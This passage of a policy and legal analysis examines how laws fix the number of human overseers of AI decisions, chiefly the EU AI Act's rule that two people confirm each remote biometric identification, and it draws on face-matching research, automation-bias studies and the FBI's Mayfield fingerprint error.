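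The convention is not yet in force. Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June, and in October 2026 the Dutch database still showed only one ratification, the EU's of 15 May 2026. Canada has signed but not ratified, and South Korea has done neither. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them by member states of the Council. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are. The convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last of the four came in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

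### Whether the law should fix a number

The usual argument for open wording is that AI systems differ too much for one figure to suit them all. A checklist from EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere. Canada's impact levels partly answer this objection, since a rule can require more oversight at each higher level. But a level reflects how much a decision matters, not how long it takes to check. A one-page form and a 200-page immigration file could both be at Level III, and a ten-minute minimum would be longer than the form needs and far too short for the file.

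A fixed number can also become outdated as technology changes. A limit of 60 files an hour might suit software that shows the officer only a score, but make little sense once the software highlights the medical evidence behind it. Changing a treaty takes the agreement of many states, so an outdated figure in the convention could remain for years. Canada's government, however, amended its directive in 2021, 2023 and 2025, and could have corrected a bad figure each time.

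A legal minimum can also become a target. If a law requires one reviewer, a department with three may struggle to justify the other two in its next budget.

The drawback of an open rule is that people who must follow it can't tell when they have done enough. A witness who had worked on the Canadian directive told parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that those implementing it had looked for "the acceptable standards or the bar that they'd need to meet", and that nobody had developed one. UK law treats a decision differently if a person was meaningfully involved in it, and the British data protection regulator reports evidence that organisations apply "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently (ICO, 2026). We should expect some inconsistency, because a rule that adapts to context will produce different arrangements in different places. It becomes a defect when two organisations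 with much the same system and risks do very different things, and the regulator can't say which is wrong.

CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, asked the Korean ministry for more precise definitions in the draft decree. Its main concerns were transparency, which systems count as high-impact, impact assessments and procedure. The number of supervisors was not among them, possibly because a duty that leaves the number open suits companies.

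A vague oversight requirement could lead to understaffing. Organisations often automate to save money, and once the software is running, reviewers are an obvious remaining cost. If the law requires only "a human", the cheapest way to comply is to give one person a very large number of files. This argument is based on incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. Policy Options' *Carney’s AI push risks harm as Ottawa automates public services* (2026) cites immigration errors and social-assistance breakdowns in Canada as examples of services failing without human judgement. Such failures are a good reason to involve people, but they don't show that vague law caused the shortage of reviewers or that a fixed number would have prevented it.

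The case for fixing a number seems strongest where the task is much the same from one system to the next. Peer review fits fairly well, because the experts use a common checklist whatever the software does, and Canada has fixed a number for it. Deciding individual cases varies far more, so a law could instead require each organisation to set, justify and publish its own figures for reviewers and time per case. South Korea has some of the rules this would need. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* describes a duty to post the main contents of the risk management plan and other measures online. If those postings included the number of cases per supervisor, a regulator could at least ask why one company allows 84 seconds per case and its competitor ten minutes.

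The table sets the three texts against the four questions about oversight. The entries on Canada's human decision-maker follow the 2023 text.

| Question | Canada's directive | South Korea's Act and decree | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must oversee? | A human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV; experts review the system at Levels II to IV | People whom the business assigns, under a named manager | Each party decides |
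| How many people? | One per final decision; at least one peer reviewer at Levels II and III, at least two at Level IV | No number of supervisors in Article 34 or in Baker Botts' account of the decree | No number |
| At which stages? | Impact assessment at design and before launch; peer review before launch; human decisions and monitoring during use | Mainly during operation, with intervention and inspection planned in advance | The whole lifecycle |
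| For how long? | No minimum time per case or maximum shift; the department sets the monitoring schedule | No watch length in those sources; the business sets the inspection schedule | No period for any overseer's work |

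## The EU rule that two people must confirm a biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to confirm each remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it. The article allows an exemption for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Canada's directive instead sets a minimum number of experts to examine a system before launch.

### Which systems the rule covers

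The rule applies to the remote biometric identification systems listed in point 1(a) of Annex III. The Act explains this term in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give its reasons and help courts interpret its articles. According to the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, the main test is whether the system identifies people without their active involvement. The term covers any type of biometric data, so it includes software that picks out a known voice from a recording as well as face-recognition cameras. It also covers both live comparisons and those made months later, although the timing affects which other rules the police must follow.

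The rule does not cover biometric verification, such as unlocking a phone or opening an office door. According to the recital, this is because verification is likely to have only a minor impact on fundamental rights, whereas remote identification may process the data of many people without their involvement.

The examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page help show when the rule applies. Suppose a burglar breaks into a warehouse and detectives collect the footage from eight cameras. If software only follows the same unknown face from one camera to the next, the rule does not apply, because the system compares faces within a closed set without naming anyone. The rule applies once the detectives compare the burglar's face with an outside database to find out who he is.

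### What the deployer may not do

The deployer may take "no action or decision" based on the identification until two people have confirmed it. Until then, the football club can't send a steward after the man near gate 4 or call the police on that basis. Presumably it can't ask him his name either, even though that may be the quickest way to discover that the software is wrong. The club can still act on other grounds, for example if a steward remembers throwing him out last month.

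On a literal reading, the rule also covers a match that the police treat only as a lead. If detectives request a man's phone records because the software named him as the burglar, that request is an action based on the identification, even if they later arrest him on other evidence. The rule's reach is less clear when the software returns a ranked list of twenty faces and a detective picks the sixth. The police could argue that the detective, not the system, made the identification. That argument seems weak, because the detective chose from faces that the system had selected, and accepting it would let a provider avoid the rule by making its software display a few more faces.

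The rule applies only to matches, so nobody has to check the result when the software fails to recognise a banned fan. The second person can therefore stop the club from pursuing the wrong man, but can't help it find someone the software missed. They may also occasionally reject a correct match.

The rule restricts what deployers do, but it is formally a requirement on oversight measures, in an article about how providers design their systems. The provider can build the check into the software, for example by disabling the "send steward" button until two people have confirmed the match from separate accounts. Or it can describe, in the instructions for use, a procedure for the club to follow. A club that ignored such a procedure would probably breach its duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions. If the provider omitted the two-person check altogether, the provider would be in breach,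 but the club's position would be less certain. A cautious club would follow the rule anyway, since the article's wording plainly restricts what a deployer may do.

### What counts as two separate checks

The checkers must be "natural persons", so a second algorithm doesn't count. According to Recital 73, the two can come from one or more entities and can include the person operating the system. The club therefore needs only one person besides the guard already at the screen. A shop with a single guard at night could send the image to a security contractor in another city, whose employee would be the second checker.

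The recital bases the rule on the significant consequences that an incorrect match can have for people. It also says that the rule should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient. Article 12(3) requires the logs of these systems to identify the people involved in the check.

A log is good evidence that someone pressed a button, but it doesn't reliably show what they did beforehand. Suppose the club's log has confirmations at 14:02:07 and 14:02:09. Two guards may have already studied the photographs, one may have looked while the other only clicked, or one guard may have used both accounts. An inspector could at least look for suspiciously short intervals, if the system records the times.

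Each checker must verify and confirm the identification. "Verify" implies some examination of the match, and "confirm" implies a conclusion that it is right. A guard who studies the photographs and can't decide has tried to verify the match but has not confirmed it.

"Separately" is harder to interpret. It could mean only that each person must carry out their own check, so two guards couldn't look at the screen together and press one button. It could also require the checks to be independent, with neither person knowing the other's answer. The weaker reading better fits the recital, which refers to separate verifications by different persons, accepts log entries as proof of them, and doesn't mention hiding one person's answer from the other. The purpose of the rule favours the stronger reading, since a second person who follows the first gives little protection against an incorrect match.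 A court could adopt either reading, but the absence of the word "independently" supports the weaker one.

Both people need "the necessary competence, training and authority", the same qualities that Article 26(2) requires of all overseers. Authority presumably includes the power to reject an identification, which a trainee who would get into trouble for contradicting the shift manager doesn't have. The rule sets no test of how well the checkers can compare faces, and experiments are needed to show whether a second checker catches more errors.

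### How the wording changed

The Commission proposed the rule in April 2021. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prints that version beside the amendment that Parliament adopted in June 2023. The Commission's version already prohibited any action or decision before at least two people had verified and confirmed the identification. The rest came later:

| Version of Article 14(5) | "Separately" | Competence, training and authority | Exemption |
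|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | No | No | No |
| Council's position, November 2022 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | No | Yes | No |
| Negotiating draft, December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The word "separately" and the exemption both came from the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate laws. France chaired the Council in early 2022 and circulated a rewrite of the sections on high-risk systems on 13 January, according to Statewatch (2022). The Czech government took over the chair in July and prepared several further drafts. By 25 November, both additions were in the text for ministers, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). That version also had most of what is now recital 73, including the statements about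 the operator, the logs and unnecessary delay.

The Council thus tightened the rule for everyone else while allowing an exemption for the police. The exemption may have made the stricter rule easier for the Council to accept, but its note to ministers doesn't connect the two changes.

The final wording combines the two institutions' additions. In *The Member States’ Wish List*, Henning published a text that the Council presented in December 2023, during the last round of closed negotiations with Parliament and the Commission. Most of that document lists what the governments still hoped to obtain, but Article 14(5) is labelled "Draft agreement". Only small changes followed. The draft lifted the requirement "in cases where" the law considered it disproportionate, while the adopted Act says "where". The older phrase suggested a case-by-case judgement slightly more, but the change was probably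 just tidying.

### Who argued over the police exemption

The Council's published reasons are general. According to its 2022 note, the changes for law enforcement were meant to ensure an "appropriate level of flexibility", subject to safeguards, and to protect confidential operational data. The note does not explain why a second check would be too burdensome for the police. The adopted recital adds only that the exemption reflects the "specificities" of policing, migration, border control and asylum, without saying what these are.

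Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. It reports that France engineered amendments to the Act, and that France and others pushed to change the rules on how police and border officials use AI in public spaces. France therefore plausibly supported the exemption, but this isn't evidence that it proposed this particular sentence.

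Civil society organisations, by contrast, asked lawmakers to reject the exemption. The *Annex* to their statement on police technology calls for strong human oversight to apply consistently throughout the Act, especially to high-risk systems used by police, migration and security authorities. They would have preferred a complete ban on anyone using remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, so the two-person rule was at most a fallback.

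The exemption seems to have attracted little attention. Ceraulo and Reis (2023), in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, criticised the Council for weakening the duties of police and migration authorities. Their list of five ways the Council's text departed from the Commission's draft includes wider use of live facial recognition and secrecy about which systems the police use, but not the two-person rule.

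The governments did make a concession for the law enforcement exceptions as a group. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a January 2024 note from the Council's presidency to the ambassadors, reports that the deal preserved all of them. In return, the Council had to accept that data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the conditions of the EU's police data law, would supervise high-risk systems in law enforcement.

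### How the exemption works

A police force must have two people confirm each identification unless "Union or national law" considers the requirement disproportionate, so whether detectives in a given country need a second checker depends on legislation outside the Act. Article 14(5) does not specify whether a statute must expressly declare the requirement disproportionate, or whether it may exempt all police searches rather than only some, such as urgent ones.

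National laws that lift the two-person requirement may be hard to track, because Article 14(5) does not require member states to notify the Commission of them. A state that allows the police to use live identification, by contrast, must notify the Commission of its rules. National parliaments also still have time to pass laws lifting the requirement, which does not bind anyone before December 2027.

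There is a reasonable case for some exemption. If a child has been abducted and a camera finds a possible match at three in the morning, a small police force might lose valuable minutes looking for a second qualified officer. But the requirement is already easy to meet, because the operator counts as one of the two people, the other can work for a different organisation, and a log entry may be enough proof. A narrow exemption for emergencies would cover the abduction. A blanket exemption is harder to defend, because the rule exists to prevent the harm an incorrect match can do, and the police can arrest the wrong person, which is more harmful than a football club refusing them entry.

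### A police search of recorded footage

The detectives who compare the warehouse burglar's face with a database are using a high-risk system. The European Commission's examples of such systems include a nearly identical case, in which the image of a suspected burglar comes from a camera on private property. Two people must therefore confirm a match before the detectives act on it, unless EU or national law exempts them.

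Article 26(10) imposes a different check on police searches of recorded material. According to the presidency's 2024 note, the police must request authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They can ask beforehand or within 48 hours. The adopted article exempts the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A first attempt to identify the burglar by face seems to fit that exemption, so the detectives may not need authorisation.

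Even when the police have authorisation for a search, it is a poor substitute for a second checker. A judge who approves the search in advance decides whether the police have a good enough reason to look, and can't know whether the match will be right. Another part of Article 26(10) is more relevant. It forbids the police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the basis of the system's output, and it has no exemption like the one in Article 14(5). A police force exempt from the two-person rule therefore still couldn't arrest someone on the match alone, though one officer's judgement might be enough to satisfy Article 26(10).

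Live searches face stricter rules. Article 5 prohibits the police from using real-time remote identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. Kindt (2025), in *EU biometric data regulation*, summarises these as targeted searches for victims or missing persons, certain threats to life or of terrorist attack, and finding people suspected of specific serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In an urgent case, the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. The two-person rule also applies, unless the law exempts the police from it.

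### A watchlist camera at a stadium gate

Suppose the club moves its cameras to the turnstiles, where each fan has to stop in front of one before the barrier opens. The software still compares every face with the list of banned people. According to the Commission's examples, a system that detects banned people through direct access control at a stadium entrance is not remote, because people must actively step in front of it to get in. Article 14(5) would then not apply, so one guard could turn a fan away because of a match, or the barrier could stay shut automatically.

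This interpretation is debatable. Recital 17 excludes systems that confirm a person's identity solely to let them into premises, but the watchlist system searches for particular people to keep them out. Another of the Commission's examples, a corridor that recognises concertgoers as they walk through, is easier to accept as active involvement because those people registered with the system beforehand. Neither banned fans nor innocent fans who look like them have registered, and they walk up to the gate only because they have no other way to see the game.

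The result also fits badly with the reason for the rule. An incorrect match keeps a fan out of the game whether it happens at the turnstile or twenty metres earlier, but only the camera on the approach, which scans people who are merely walking past, clearly needs two checkers. If someone throws a flare during the game and the club later compares the footage with a database to identify the culprit, the Commission places that search within the class. The club could therefore need two people to confirm a match from that search, but only one to confirm a match that gets a fan refused at the turnstile.

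The Commission's examples do not bind the courts, so a fan who was wrongly turned away could still argue that the gate camera counts as remote. In the meantime, clubs have an incentive to prefer cameras at the gate.

### A shop looking for known thieves

A shop installs a camera above its entrance and compares everyone who comes in with photographs of people it has caught stealing. The Commission's list has no such example, but the system fits recital 17 well because customers walk through an open door without doing anything for the camera. Two people must therefore confirm a match before a guard approaches the customer. This requirement might not apply if the shop installed a barrier that opened only after a scan, because the shop could then rely on the Commission's reasoning about the stadium gate.

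The shop can't use the police exemption because the Act defines law enforcement as activities carried out by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. A guard who protects the shop's own stock is neither part of such an authority nor acting on its behalf.

Data protection law is the bigger obstacle. Kindt points out that the AI Act does not ban remote identification by private organisations in public places, but that the GDPR also applies. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but a thief is unlikely to give it, and the shop can't realistically get it from every other customer. The more promising exception, for a substantial public interest, requires a basis in EU or national law. Without that basis, the shop can't legally run the system, even with a second guard.

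### How much the rule still covers

These cases suggest that the rule may apply to very few systems. National law can exempt the police, the GDPR prevents many private organisations from using such systems, and some of the remaining cameras are at gates.

That conclusion is too strong for now, because the police must follow the rule until a law exempts them. But how much the rule covers depends heavily on what legislatures do. Of the Commission's seven examples of the class, at least three look like police work: the burglar, the comparison of child abuse images with a database of suspects, and the search for a terrorist living undercover. The stadium footage may be a fourth, if the police do the searching. These examples don't establish how organisations use the technology in practice, but a broad exemption in one country would remove many of the cases in which an incorrect match is most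 serious.

The remaining cases would be a strange mixture. The rule might cover a city council that installs remote identification for public security, Kindt's example, if the council isn't acting as or for a law enforcement authority. It might also cover a private company with a sound legal basis under the GDPR. Another of the Commission's examples is software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive. Read literally, the rule would require two archivists to confirm that a man in old footage is a former minister before anyone relied on the match to label the clip. The provider might be able to argue that the archive software isn't high-risk under Article 6(3), which removes some low-risk systems from that class. If that argument failed, the archive would need two people to check a match for a harmless task, even though an exempt police force could make an arrest after only one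 person had checked the match.

### What the text leaves open

Article 14(5) does not clearly prevent the second person from seeing the first person's answer. If "separately" has only its weaker meaning, the second guard could open an alert already marked "confirmed by supervisor" and add another confirmation. A provider could prevent this by hiding the first answer until the second person has entered theirs, which would cost little and satisfy either reading.

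The text doesn't mention disagreement either. If one guard confirms the match and the other rejects it, the club can't act, but it could ask a third guard. If the third guard confirmed the match, "at least two" people would have done so, which satisfies the rule. Suppose each guard wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two guards would both confirm one false match in a hundred. If a third guard settled disagreements, nearly three in a hundred would get through, and if the club kept asking more guards until two had confirmed, all false matches would eventually get through. A sensible procedure would treat a rejection as final unless new evidence turned up, but the rule does not require this.

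The rule sets no minimum time for a check. Two guards who each glance at the photographs for a second can provide two confirmations, and the club could cite the recital's warning about unnecessary delay to defend such quick checks. An inspector could reply that a one-second glance isn't verification but, as with the hiring tool, would have no figure to cite.

Finally, the rule apparently lets both people rely on the same evidence. The software might display "94 per cent match" above the two photographs, and that score might sway both guards. Someone who reads only the score has arguably not verified anything, because the score is part of the identification that needs checking. But the rule doesn't require the provider to hide the score, or the club to give the second guard a different photograph, so both guards could be judging the man near gate 4 from the same badly lit picture.

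## Whether two people catch more false face matches than one

In 2021, when the Commission proposed the two-person rule, the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst pointed out that the proposal gave no reason why two overseers are better than one for biometrics. Laux repeats the criticism. The recital in the adopted Act mentions the harm that an incorrect match can do, which is a reason to check carefully but doesn't explain why the club needs a second guard rather than a better-trained first one.

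Laux suggests that the rule might protect against bad incentives. A guard with a grudge against the man near gate 4 would have to persuade a colleague before having him thrown out. If the rule is instead meant to improve judgement, Laux argues, it should require three people, because two are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements.

The explanation from incentives is plausible, but only for wrongly confirmed matches. Since both guards must confirm a match, either can block a correct one, so a guard whose cousin is on the banned list can let him in. Whether Laux is right about judgement depends on which mistakes matter most.

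### The arithmetic of a second and third checker

Suppose one guard confirms 15 per cent of false matches and 90 per cent of true ones. If two such guards judge independently and both must confirm a match, they confirm only 2.25 per cent of false matches (0.15 × 0.15), but also only 81 per cent of true ones (0.9 × 0.9).

With three guards and a majority vote, a false match is accepted if at least two guards confirm it. The probability of this is 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³, or about 6.1 per cent. The same calculation gives a 97.2 per cent probability that a true match is accepted.

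Suppose the stadium's software produces 1,000 alerts in a season, 900 of them false. The last row of the table covers two guards who tend to make the same mistakes, a case explained below.

| Who decides | False matches confirmed | True matches confirmed | Innocent fans stopped | Banned fans missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 15% | 90% | 135 | 10 |
| Two who must agree, unrelated errors | 2.25% | 81% | 20 | 19 |
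| Majority of three, unrelated errors | 6.1% | 97.2% | 55 | 3 |
| Two who must agree, correlated errors (ρ = 0.5) | 8.6% | 85.5% | 78 | 15 |

Requiring two people to agree protects innocent fans best, but adding a third voter catches most of the banned fans whom a pair would miss. With this mixture of alerts, the pair makes fewer mistakes in total, 39 against about 57 for the three. If half the alerts were true, the three would make far fewer, about 44 against 106 for the pair. Laux's preference for a third person is therefore right for some mixtures of alerts and wrong for others. It is also wrong if the aim is only to avoid acting on false matches.

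The club could also reduce false confirmations by telling its one guard to be stricter, which costs nothing, so a second guard is worth paying for only if two people do better than one strict person. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection theory to face checks. The theory provides a way to compare the two options by measuring how well a person can tell true matches from false ones, called sensitivity or d′, separately from how readily that person says "same". The formula is d′ = z(true matches confirmed) − z(false matches confirmed), where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve.

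The guard in the example has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.04, or 2.32. Being stricter lowers the percentages of both true and false matches that the guard confirms, but does not change d′. A guard strict enough to confirm only 81 per cent of true matches, as the pair does, would still confirm about 7.5 per cent of false ones. The pair confirms only 2.25 per cent of false matches, so the second guard adds information as well as strictness.

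### When both guards make the same mistake

The figures so far assume that the guards' errors are unrelated. If each guard wrongly confirms a share p of false matches, the share that both confirm is p² + ρp(1−p), where ρ is the correlation between their errors, 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the guards always err together. With p = 0.15 and ρ = 0.5, the pair wrongly confirms 0.0225 + 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 8.6 per cent of false matches, nearly four times the 2.25 per cent for unrelated errors.

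The pair's rate of 8.6 per cent is still better than 15 per cent, but most of the improvement now comes from strictness. With the same correlation, the pair confirms 85.5 per cent of true matches. A single guard strict enough to confirm the same share would wrongly confirm about 10.4 per cent of false ones. The club would therefore be paying a second guard to reduce wrong confirmations from 10.4 to 8.6 per cent of false matches.

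Two guards' errors can correlate even if the guards never meet, because some false matches are harder to spot than others. Suppose that four in five false matches are easy, and a guard wrongly confirms 5 per cent of them. The rest show near-doubles, and a guard wrongly confirms 55 per cent of those. Each guard's average is still 15 per cent, but two guards in separate rooms would both confirm 6.25 per cent of all false matches, nearly all of them near-doubles.

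A third voter helps little here. The majority would confirm 12.1 per cent of false matches, hardly better than one guard. When most people get a face wrong, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Laux warns generally that groups can amplify their members' errors, and majority voting is one way this can happen without discussion.

There is good evidence that such faces exist. In *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching*, White, Burton and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate how similar two photographs looked, and found that some pairs of strangers consistently looked more alike than some pairs showing the same person. They expect this on any such test, because two photographs of the same face can differ more than the faces of two people.

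Face recognition software makes the problem worse, because it shows the guard only the strangers who look alike. Edakoth and colleagues tested this with four commercial algorithms and photographs of about 2,000 people. They set thresholds at which each algorithm would wrongly match between one in a thousand and one in a million pairs of different people, and collected the false matches at each threshold. They showed 801 untrained volunteers twelve pairs each, nine false matches and three true ones, without revealing what the algorithm had decided. The volunteers caught some of the false matches, but were less likely to catch those that had passed stricter thresholds. Their accuracy also depended on which algorithm had made the mistakes.

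The researchers chose the most similar faces in each range, so the results are closer to a worst case than to an average shift. Still, the pattern is a problem for the stadium. Edakoth and colleagues note that searching a database requires a stricter threshold than a one-to-one check to give the same protection against false matches, because the search compares each face with many others. If the software checks 40,000 fans against a watchlist of 1,000 people, it makes 40 million comparisons. Even an error rate of one in a million would produce 40 false matches per game, and these would be the most convincing of the wrong pairs.

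### Experiments with pairs of people

Psychologists call the guard's task unfamiliar face matching, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger or two different people. Most people find it surprisingly hard. Much of the research uses the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which is easier than matching the face of a man in a crowd because its photographs are sharp, front-facing and taken on the same day.

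White and colleagues started with the answers of 300 people who had each judged 168 pairs alone. On average, people correctly judged 92 per cent of the true matches and 88 per cent of the false ones. The researchers then used a computer to form random groups and combine their answers by majority vote. Groups of four beat individuals, and groups of 32 were right 99.2 per cent of the time, but groups of two did worse than one person.

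That last result seems to count heavily against the two-person rule, but it comes from how the researchers treated ties. When one member of a pair said "same" and the other "different", they recorded "same". Under that convention, either person can confirm a match alone. With unrelated errors at the average rates, such a pair would wrongly confirm nearly 23 per cent of false matches. The EU rule treats a tie in the opposite way, since nobody may act on it, and the same calculation then gives 1.4 per cent. (White and colleagues report that pairs also did worse on true matches. This is puzzling, because counting ties as "same" should only increase the number of true matches that a pair confirms.)

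In later studies they asked for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers and averaged them. In one, 30 people rated the 40 hardest pairs from the test on a seven-point scale from "sure different" to "sure same". The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a random pair showing the same person would be rated higher than a random pair showing different people (the area under the curve, or AUC). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Individuals averaged 0.81, groups of two 0.88, groups of four 0.94 and groups of eight 0.97.

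Two independent people therefore know more between them than one, contrary to what Laux's remark about groups of two would suggest. Averaging their ratings helps because an unsure person has less influence on the result than a confident one. However, the two-person rule requires both guards to confirm a match, even if one is certain, the other is slightly doubtful, and their average rating favours a match. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise faces in blurry images, found no evidence that organisations average ratings in practice.

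Pairs who work together also do better than individuals. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, had 36 students judge faces alone, then in pairs, then alone again. The pairs discussed each face and gave one joint answer. They were right 93.9 per cent of the time, but the better member of each pair had already scored 90.6 per cent alone, and a difference that small could be due to chance. In a second experiment with harder photographs, of male models, pairs scored 86.7 per cent against 80.6 per cent for their better members, a clear improvement.

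In another of their experiments, people who gave their answers aloud to a researcher in the room did no better than people who worked alone, which suggests that the pairs benefited from discussion and not just from company. The weaker partner also did better alone after working in a pair, while a control group that always worked alone did not improve with practice.

These results don't directly support the EU rule. Dowsett and Burton's students looked at one screen and gave one answer, which the word "separately" in Article 14(5) seems to rule out. Dowsett and Burton also reported only overall accuracy, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from catching false matches. The experiments suggest that separation has a drawback, because guards who can't talk can't point out to each other that the ears are different.

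Choosing better guards might help as much as adding more of them. In Dowsett and Burton's first experiment, scores on the Glasgow test ranged from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent. A club that tested its guards and moved the lowest scorers to other duties could improve a lot without hiring anyone.

### Specialists and algorithms

Some people are much better at this than the average guard. Forensic facial examiners learn to compare faces feature by feature, while "super-recognisers" have an unusual natural ability. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97 per cent on a difficult test with pairs of photographs, forensic examiners 90 per cent and students 82 per cent. On a second test, picking a person from a list of candidates produced by software, the scores were 76, 69 and 46 per cent. With only seven super-recognisers, their lead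 over the examiners could be chance, but they scored well above the students on both tests. The second test is closer to many police searches, and the super-recognisers still got about a quarter of it wrong.

In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) tested people and four algorithms built between 2015 and 2017 on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The median AUC was 0.93 for forensic examiners, 0.83 for super-recognisers and 0.68 for students, and the best algorithm scored 0.96. Averaging several examiners' ratings was more accurate than using one examiner's ratings. But averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging those of two examiners.

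The algorithm scores are now out of date. According to Edakoth and colleagues, modern systems can miss fewer than 1 per cent of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs, at least on good photographs. The more lasting finding is that a partner who makes different mistakes can help more than another expert of the same kind. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners agree with each other more than super-recognisers do. That is reassuring when the examiners are right, but it might also mean that a second examiner repeats more of the first one's errors. An examiner paired with a super-recogniser might do better than two of either, but this would need to be tested.

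The club can't apply the best combination by counting the software as its second checker. The law is one reason. The other is that the software has already selected which faces to show the guard, so every false match the guard sees is one the software has wrongly matched.

### What a displayed score does to the people checking it

If both guards see the software's verdict or score, it can push them in the same direction.

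*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested whether people hold on to a judgement they have already made. The 129 participants looked at two faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated algorithm that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and then gave a final answer. Average accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. But when the algorithm was wrong, accuracy fell by 31 to 45 per cent of its starting level, depending on the viewing time. When participants had called their first answer a guess, they changed it a third of the time.

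Sterz and colleagues discuss letting guards form a view before they see the machine's answer, but this remedy may therefore not be enough if guards can still revise that view. The club would also have to keep the first answer. The study is limited because the algorithm made only six errors and the faces had disappeared by the time people answered, whereas a guard could look again.

A more detailed score doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the third experiment of *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 75 people judged faces with an algorithm's verdict beside them, and half the time they also saw a similarity percentage. The percentage improved their overall performance by only 1.13 per cent, and it didn't help when the verdict was wrong. Wrong verdicts lowered performance by 29.2 per cent.

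A percentage may still be safer than the word "match" alone. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave one group a similarity score and another only a verdict. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict leaned towards "match" and were overconfident about difficult faces. The algorithm was never wrong, so the study can't show whether either display helps people catch an error. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people and algorithms tended to go wrong on the same faces. The faces that an algorithm gets wrong are therefore likely to be ones that guards also struggle to judge for themselves.

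Confidence scores can change how similar two faces look. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 people compared a photograph of a robber with three candidates, to whom the researchers had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber on a seven-point scale, and the average ratings were 4.21 for the candidate with the 98, 3.58 for the 90 and 3.20 for the 84. Nearly three quarters of the participants identified one of the three as the robber, although all three were presumably innocent lookalikes. Most participants also failed an attention check, so they may have been less careful than a guard whose job depends on the answer.

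Two guards who both see a score of "98" are therefore poor independent checkers, even if they never speak. Hiding the score from at least one of them would make their judgments less correlated, but some correlation would remain because both would still know from the alert that the software had matched the faces. The volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study didn't know what the algorithm had decided, so real guards may catch fewer false matches than they did.

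### The Mayfield fingerprint

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. The Act doesn't mention the tendency to follow a colleague, which can matter just as much when two people check the same match.

In a 2004 FBI case, four people in turn agreed on a false fingerprint match. Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid had killed about 190 people that March, and the Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database, which returned a list of similar prints, and an examiner concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the identification, and the head of the unit agreed. In April, the Spanish police told the FBI that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its result and arrested Mayfield in May.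 A court-appointed expert then examined the print and also said it was his. On the same day, the Spanish police announced that it belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody.

Four people had confirmed one false match. If each had independently had a 15 per cent chance of making that mistake, far more than anyone would expect of a fingerprint examiner, all four would have made it only about once in 2,000 false matches. But everyone after the first examiner knew that somebody had already made the identification, so their errors were not independent. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's inspector general, criticised that method of verification. It also found that the prints were unusually similar, and that examiners had started to see details in the blurred Spanish print after studying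 Mayfield's.

We can't tell from one famous failure how often verification fails. We also can't separate the two causes, since prints that similar might have fooled four examiners working independently. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study by Dror and Charlton in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had judged before. The examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements when told that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The prints were the same, so similarity can't explain the changes.

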